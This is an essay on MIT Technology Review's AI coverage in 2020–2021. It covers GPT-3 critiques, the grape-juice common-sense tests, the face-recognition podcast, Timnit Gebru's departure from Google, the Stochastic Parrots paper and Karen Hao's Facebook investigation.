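Will Douglas Heaven assessed GPT-3 for the magazine on July 20 in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020). Several users' results supported the first half of the headline. Arram Sabeti, a developer in San Francisco, had used GPT-3 to write songs, stories, press releases and technical manuals. Sharif Shameem, another developer, got it to write code for web pages from plain descriptions of what he wanted, such as a button that looks like a watermelon. The artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title,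 the name of the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and it produced a passable story about Twitter in Jerome's style.

Heaven wrote that GPT-3 still produced sexist and racist language and made howlers that showed a lack of common sense. Even its successes read to him like cut-and-paste jobs, and he compared the program to a vast scrapbook of text snippets from the internet. He put the results down to excellent engineering rather than "genuine smarts", and the subheading said that GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence".

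The scrapbook theory was shaky even then. Heaven admitted in the same paragraph that it wasn't clear what went on inside GPT-3, which should have made him less sure that nothing intelligent was happening there. His own examples also fit the theory badly. Jerome died in 1927, so GPT-3 could not have found a passage of his about Twitter to paste. It had to combine a style from one place with a subject from another, and if that counts as cutting and pasting, so does much human writing.

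Heaven was right to resist the excitement, though. Sabeti had written in *GPT-3*, the post Heaven linked to, that "full AGI might not be too far away". He also said there that for about two-thirds of his examples he had tried a few times and picked the best, so readers were judging GPT-3 by its better outputs. Heaven also quoted Altman, whose forecast was the better of the two in the article. Altman called the hype "way too much" and GPT-3 "just a very early glimpse" of how AI would change the world.

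### Grape juice

A month later the magazine published *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), a harsher assessment by outside critics Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They asked whether the program was an important step toward AGI and answered, "We doubt it."

They repeatedly asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3, but the company put them off while giving access freely to the media. They considered this a serious breach of scientific ethics. A colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, had access and ran their prompts, but this arrangement limited the number of tests. It also illustrated Hao's complaint about secrecy, since OpenAI wanted to learn its model's limits but was keeping out two people eager to identify them.

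Marcus and Davis described the start of an everyday situation, and GPT-3 continued the text. In the best-known example, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell it. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Grape juice is harmless, and shops sell it mixed with cranberry juice.

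Marcus and Davis also tested other kinds of common sense. GPT-3 suggested sawing a door in half to get a table through the doorway, and having a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. When they told it that some clothes were still at the dry cleaner's and asked where the clothes were, it replied that it had a lot of clothes. Marcus had asked GPT-2 the same question, and he and Davis thought that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit".

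Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3's grape-juice answer ended in a death because phrases like those in their prompt are often followed by one. A person would instead have thought about what happens when the two juices mix. They concluded that GPT-3 learns how words relate to other words and never infers anything about the world.

GPT-3's answer may instead show a good grasp of fiction and tell us little about what the model had learned about juice. The prompt was the opening of a story, not a question about whether the drink was safe. A story that dwells on a strange ingredient, a lost sense of smell and a reckless gulp is usually about poison, so a death is a plausible ending.

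The two critics anticipated this objection and tested it. They told GPT-3 that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, repeated the juice story and asked it to choose between two labelled answers. It correctly chose "safe". They argued that you cannot rely on any one wording because you cannot know in advance which will produce the right answer. They also rejected the optimists' conclusion that the model had the knowledge and was merely confused by the question.

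The reply is a sound warning to users, because a tool is not much use if it gives the right answer only after someone who already knows it has found the right wording. But the reply doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge, since people also answer badly when they misunderstand a question. And the successful test was weak evidence for the optimists, because a random guess would have been right half the time.

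### The reruns

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, gave GPT-3 questions like Marcus's and got better answers by changing the prompts and settings. He reached the opposite conclusion to Marcus's about the model, arguing in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks gain new abilities as they receive more data and computing power. Many people, himself included, had expected the benefits of size to run out before GPT-3, but the benefits had continued.

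Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, followed the dispute through later models in his post *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022). Marcus had published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 solved many of them. Marcus and Davis then found problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and a newer version solved many of those. Alexander inferred that a model's mistakes show how good it is at the moment but very little about the limits of the method.

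Marcus's side replied, fairly, that once an essay has made a question famous, the question and its solution may end up in the next model's training text, and that a company can also fix embarrassing errors one at a time. A correct answer to the grape-juice problem in 2022 was therefore poor evidence of common sense in general. New problems, ideally ones that nobody had solved, would be a better test.

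Models have since had that test. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude had no existing proof to copy.

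Claude, like GPT-3, began as a large model trained to predict text. Developers have since added a great deal of further training, much of it by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Even if this later training mattered more, it needed a capable language model to start from, and GPT-3 was an early demonstration of how to get one. Heaven's claim that GPT-3 would bring true intelligence no closer was wrong, unless "true intelligence" means something that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require. If he meant that, he should have defined the term.

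The warnings about reliability have held up much better. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) on a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The mathematics doesn't refute Marcus and Davis on this point either. People accept Alpöge's proof because a separate program checked it, and a voter asking a chatbot about a polling place has no such check. Heaven's concern about bigoted output was also justified. He noted that further training had reduced it in GPT-2, and AI companies have had to work hard on such training ever since.

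### The October feature on AGI

That October, Heaven (2020) asked in a long feature, *Artificial general intelligence*, whether AGI was close and whether it even made sense to try to build it. He traced the modern idea to Webmind, a dot-com startup in New York founded by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Shane Legg worked there before he helped found DeepMind in 2010. *AI Talk*, a 3M Health Information Systems column that discussed the feature, credits Legg with coining the term AGI.

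Legg told Heaven that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the lunatic fringe. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, still thought it belonged there and compared belief in AGI to belief in magic. The experts could not agree on what the term meant or when AGI might arrive. The 3M columnist, who had read all this, answered "Not even close" to the question of whether AGI had arrived.

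The magazine summarized the feature by asking whether AGI was a "reckless, misleading dream" or the field's ultimate goal. "Reckless" and "misleading" are different objections, because AGI is a misleading goal if nobody can build it and a reckless one if somebody can and then loses control of it. Combining them made the risk of losing control one more reason people disagreed about AGI, when it was a separate question that deserved its own reporting. Half the staff of OpenAI, which Hao had profiled eight months earlier, expected AGI within 15 years, and whether they could control it did not depend on Togelius and Legg agreeing on a definition.

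## The podcast, the Gebru firing and Lichfield's departure, 2020 to 2021

In August 2020 the magazine started a podcast on AI, In Machines We Trust. It was free, whereas The Algorithm went only to paying subscribers by the end of that year. The host, Jennifer Strong, had created and hosted a technology podcast at The Wall Street Journal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Jennifer Strong*.

The podcast is one of the few parts of the AI coverage for which Lichfield's role is on record. In The CyberWire's *We don't know what we need, until we do with facial recognition* (2020), Strong said she had wanted for some years to make a show about AI for everybody. When she met Lichfield at a conference, she proposed a version of Planet Money, the American public radio show that explains economics to people who don't follow it, and "he said, OK, fine."

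Strong had covered policy for public radio and did not think of herself as a tech person. She believed most people stop listening once they hear that a story is about AI, so she built episodes around people affected by automated decisions.

### Police and face recognition

The podcast's largest early project was an eight-part investigation of face recognition, whose first four parts were about the police. A face recognition program turns a photograph into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for photographs in a database and returns the closest matches, though even the closest may be the wrong person.

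Robert Williams lived outside Detroit. In January 2020, police phoned him at work and told him to turn himself in, which he took for a crank call. When he got home, officers blocked his car in the driveway and arrested him in front of his children. They held him overnight before telling him that they suspected him of stealing watches, which he had not done. They then more or less let slip that a computer had picked him out. MIT Technology Review's *What happens when an algorithm gets it wrong?* presented the police's disclosure of the program as the odd part of the story. If police usually don't disclose it, nobody can say how many other people they have arrested this way.

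Strong found that police departments were all making up their own rules. Some searched the database of Clearview, a company that had collected people's pictures from social media, while others thought that was wrong. Some doctored poor images before searching. When officers in New York got no match from camera footage of a beer thief, they decided he looked like Woody Harrelson and searched with the actor's photograph. (Strong misremembered him as Woody Allen in the interview.) The search eventually led them to a man, but the program had searched for people who resembled Harrelson, not the thief. Strong's sources compared a match to a tip from a neighbour, which might justify asking questions but not an arrest.

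The other four parts covered housing and social services, sports venues, shops, and citizens using the technology to identify police officers. Strong, Ryan-Mosley and colleagues reported the part about police officers, *When the Camera Turns on Police*, in November 2020. The credits list Karen Hao among the reporters and producers, and Lichfield and executive editor Michael Reilly as editors.

Strong also interviewed people who sell these systems. The founder of a Moscow company, whose software was monitoring about 100,000 cameras, told her that it was up to people to decide what kind of world they wanted to live in. His answer is uncomfortably close to Lichfield's 2018 argument that society can direct technology's course. With that argument, a company can sell first and leave the decision to a public that may not know the cameras are there. Even Strong, who reported on face recognition,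 had not known that the toll booths she drove through were using it.

Most of the podcast's reporting on hiring software came after Lichfield left. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, reported episodes such as "Hired by an Algorithm" and "Beating the AI hiring machines", both listed in NYU Journalism's *In Machines We Trust*. The July 2021 credits, as reproduced by Play Podcasts, list Hao as one of the producers and Reilly as the only editor.

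### How Timnit Gebru left Google

Timnit Gebru was one of the researchers who had made face recognition controversial. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men. She then joined Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team. In 2020 she and five others, including Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models.

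On November 19, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, told Gebru on a video call to retract the paper. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) opens with Gebru crying on her sofa after the call. Her deadline was November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. She spent the holiday writing a six-page reply to whatever criticisms she could gather and asked what changes would satisfy the company. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it.

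Gebru gave Google a list of conditions for staying. She also emailed colleagues about how the company treated women and minorities. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the message in full. In it, she told them that writing more documents would only tire them out and suggested seeking outside pressure, for instance from members of Congress. On December 2, Google cut off her account while she was on holiday. She heard the news from the people who worked for her.

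Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that it accepted her resignation. The Swaddle reported both versions that month. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote to staff that she had said she would leave unless the company met her conditions, which it would not do. Gebru replied that she had asked to discuss a last date after her holiday.

Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions, that Google refused them and that she was prepared to leave. But she offered to negotiate a leaving date rather than resign immediately, and Google chose the day. Hao wrote that the company had "forced out" Gebru, which fairly describes the undisputed facts.

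### The paper Google wanted withdrawn

Two days later the magazine published *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Hao had obtained a draft from Bender, who asked the magazine not to print the paper because the researchers did not want such an early version in circulation. Bender also withheld the names of her co-authors at Google, who, unlike her, did not have tenure.

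Hao summarized four risks. The first was that training large models takes a great deal of electricity and money, so wealthy organizations get most of the benefit, while climate change hits poor communities hardest.

The second was the training text. Developers collect as much of the internet as they can, including its racism and sexism, and nobody can check a collection that large. The researchers added that movements such as Black Lives Matter try to establish new ways of speaking, which a model trained on a mass of older text will tend to miss. It will also miss the speech of people who write little online.

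The third risk was wasted effort, because companies can make money from programs that manipulate language well and so neglect research on programs that might understand it or need less data. The fourth was that fluent text can fool people even when no one intends it to. In 2017, for example, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and the police arrested him.

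The article helped readers because, until then, almost nobody could see the paper at the center of a furious public argument. It is weakest on the first risk. Hao repeated the five-car figure for carbon emissions, this time correctly tying it to the search for a new model design, but told readers to treat the numbers as minimums, even though the estimate for the search was far too high.

### Dean's objections

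Dean had told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". In his view it ignored too much relevant research, especially recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also complained that Google had one day to review it before it went to a conference.

Hao pointed out that the draft had 128 references. Bender told her she was open to adding more, and that the conference would review the paper itself. The draft did mention several attempts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued that they were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

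Dean had a point about the missing research on energy, even though the paper's reference list was long. But the usual remedy for a missing reference is to add it. Gebru had offered to revise the paper, and Kacholia replied without telling her what to revise. That makes it hard to believe that the literature review was the main problem.

### Gebru's interview

Hao interviewed Gebru on December 14, and MIT Technology Review (2020) published the conversation two days later and ran highlights on the podcast. By then more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a letter of protest. Google declined to comment on the interview.

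Gebru said the team had sent the draft to people who build large models, use them or study their bias, and to people likely to disagree with the paper. She had expected Google to ask for softer wording, as it had with earlier research. She did not claim to know why it had gone further, and doubted that the paper was the whole reason. Much of the interview is about being one of very few Black women in Google's research division. She said managers had hesitated to promote her because she seemed unhappy, and had shown no interest in why.

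She wanted more research that neither companies nor the military paid for, and legal protection for researchers who speak up inside companies. Without that protection, she thought, ethics teams risked becoming what Mitchell called a "fig leaf".

Hao's questions were sympathetic, and the published interview contains none about the conditions Gebru had set or the email to her colleagues, the two things on which Google based its account. Gebru may have had good answers, and readers trying to choose between the accounts needed to hear them.

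### The paper since then

The researchers presented the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, at a conference in March 2021. Google had fired Mitchell in February, and the paper listed her as Shmargaret Shmitchell, a transparent pseudonym. The researchers used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings together bits of language according to how often they occur together, without reference to what they mean.

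The practical warnings have held up well. Training the largest models now emits far more carbon than it did in 2020, though the paper's most striking figure was wrong. Since August 2025, European law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which provides some of the documentation Gebru and Bender wanted. Covert propaganda operations have routinely used machine-written text.

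The argument about wasted effort has held up worst. Large language models led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and the Lean community certified in November 2026. Whatever its other effects, the money spent on these models was hardly misdirected as research.

People still argue about whether language models are "stochastic parrots." Bender defended the idea in *The AI Con*, a 2025 book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna. The same year, Anthropic researchers studied the internal workings of one of the company's models as it wrote verse and found that it often selected a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only stitches phrases together, though it doesn't establish what "meaning" requires. Hao's article had reported that most AI researchers accepted that such models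 don't understand language, which was a stronger claim than the article needed.

### Facebook's Responsible AI team

In spring 2020 Ari Entin, who handled publicity for AI at Facebook, asked Hao whether she would like a deeper look at the company's work. She chose to write about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built some of Facebook's first ad-targeting programs and now led its Responsible AI team.

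*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) appeared on March 11, 2021. It drew on months of video calls with Quiñonero and on interviews with executives, current and former employees and outside experts. Many interviewees insisted on anonymity because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retaliation. Several of the internal documents Hao cited had already appeared in The Wall Street Journal. Her own material was mainly the interviews, the team's documentation and a list of Facebook's other projects.

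She explained how Facebook chose its algorithms. Engineers trained a model, tried it on a small share of users, and measured likes, comments and shares. If the model reduced engagement too much, they discarded it. Since people react strongly to outrageous posts, the models that passed tended to promote them. A former researcher told her that "study after study" inside Facebook had found that such models made users more polarized.

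Quiñonero's team began in April 2018 with five people and a loose brief to study the effects of Facebook's algorithms on society. One early idea was to hide comments that expressed extreme views unless a reader chose to see them. That August, Donald Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook of bias against conservatives. On September 20 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation. Bias became the team's top priority, and it then received more money and staff. Hao concluded that working on bias suited Facebook because it might prevent regulation without reducing engagement, and that this focus left nobody in charge of stopping the recommendation algorithms from spreading falsehoods.

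Hao's best example concerned two meanings of "fair". Suppose that conservatives post 200 false stories and liberals post 100. A perfect detector would flag them all, which was fair under the Responsible AI team's written guidance. According to the former researcher, the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a vice-president and prominent Republican, wanted models to affect conservatives no more than liberals. The detector would then have to let through 100 false conservative stories or flag true liberal ones. The researcher said that Kaplan's team had blocked a detector of medical misinformation on these grounds, and that a model altered to satisfy them would have "literally no impact" on the problem. That is an overstatement, since the weakened detector in this example would still catch 200 of the 300 false stories, though it would protect whichever side posted more of them.

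Facebook denied that it had pursued work on bias to protect its growth. A spokesperson said, "We built the Responsible AI team because it was the right thing to do." She added that various teams shared the work on misinformation. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, had earlier told Hao that an important, poorly defined problem needed a dedicated team. Kaplan's spokesman said the press had mischaracterized individual incidents, and he would not discuss the retraining of misinformation models on the record. The magazine corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan had used the Responsible AI team's software to test for bias.

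Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, was angrier. In tweets collected by The Next Web (2021), he told Hao that her piece was full of factual errors and "incorrect assumptions of ill intent". He blamed American polarization on cable news and talk radio, and pointed out that polarization had fallen in many other countries where people used Facebook just as much. He also objected to her account of how Facebook ranks posts and of Quiñonero's role, according to *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a summary in the newsletter The Batch. The summary noted that she had said little about Facebook's efforts against hate speech. By the company's count, AI had found about 95% of the hate speech Facebook removed in one three-month period of 2020.

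The 95% is a share of what Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much stayed up. LeCun's comparison between countries is a better argument. It is evidence that Facebook isn't the main cause of polarization, although the algorithms could still have made it worse for some users.

Later evidence supports Hao's account of Facebook's priorities better than the theory of polarization behind it. In autumn 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked thousands of internal documents in which staff warned that the ranking system rewarded outrage. But in an experiment published in 2023, academics working with the company switched some users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. Those users became no less polarized, and they saw more posts from untrustworthy sources.

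Her claim that everything Facebook did came from Zuckerberg's desire for growth was also too sweeping. Quiñonero's team had hardly any resources before it turned to bias, so the new priority mostly displaced ideas rather than working projects. But the sequence of events supports her main point, and so does Facebook's failure to name a team responsible for the problem.

MIT Technology Review's *Mark Zuckerberg still won’t address the root cause of Facebook’s misinformation problem* (2021) reported that Representative Debbie Dingell quoted the story's findings on polarization while questioning Zuckerberg at a congressional hearing on March 25. Lichfield had wanted journalism to help the people who write the rules, and here a lawmaker used the magazine's reporting in her work.

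### Lichfield leaves

Lichfield was probably still the editor when the Facebook story ran. Roush (2021), in *Wired names Lichfield its editorial director*, reported the appointment on March 2, with a start date of March 22. The story came out between those dates, after about a year's work. There is no record of whether Lichfield edited it.

At Wired, Lichfield replaced Nicholas Thompson, who had left to run The Atlantic. His new job covered the American, British, Italian and Japanese editions, according to FIPP's *Condé Nast appoints Gideon Lichfield Global Editorial Director of Wired*. That June, Wired published Simonite's long account of the Gebru case, which MIT Technology Review had also covered.

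MIT Technology Review was running a successful AI conference before Lichfield came, so MediaPost's *Gideon Lichfield Named Global Editorial Director, 'Wired'* was too generous in crediting him with adding events, podcasts, newsletters and coverage of technology's social effects. The Markup's *Michael Reilly* credits Reilly with pioneering the newsletter operation and establishing the podcast team, though Lichfield approved Strong's idea for the podcast and helped edit it.

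The magazine took four months to name a successor. In July 2021 it announced that Mat Honan of BuzzFeed News would be editor in chief (MIT Technology Review, 2021), and he started on August 17, Talking Biz News reported. Hao left in 2022 for The Wall Street Journal, where she covered technology in China.

*In Machines We Trust* continued under Strong, with Honan as co-editor of some later episodes. In spring 2023 it ran a live conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger of machines smarter than people. The last episode, "That's a wrap!", came out that August, according to the listing for MIT Technology Review's *In Machines We Trust* (2023).
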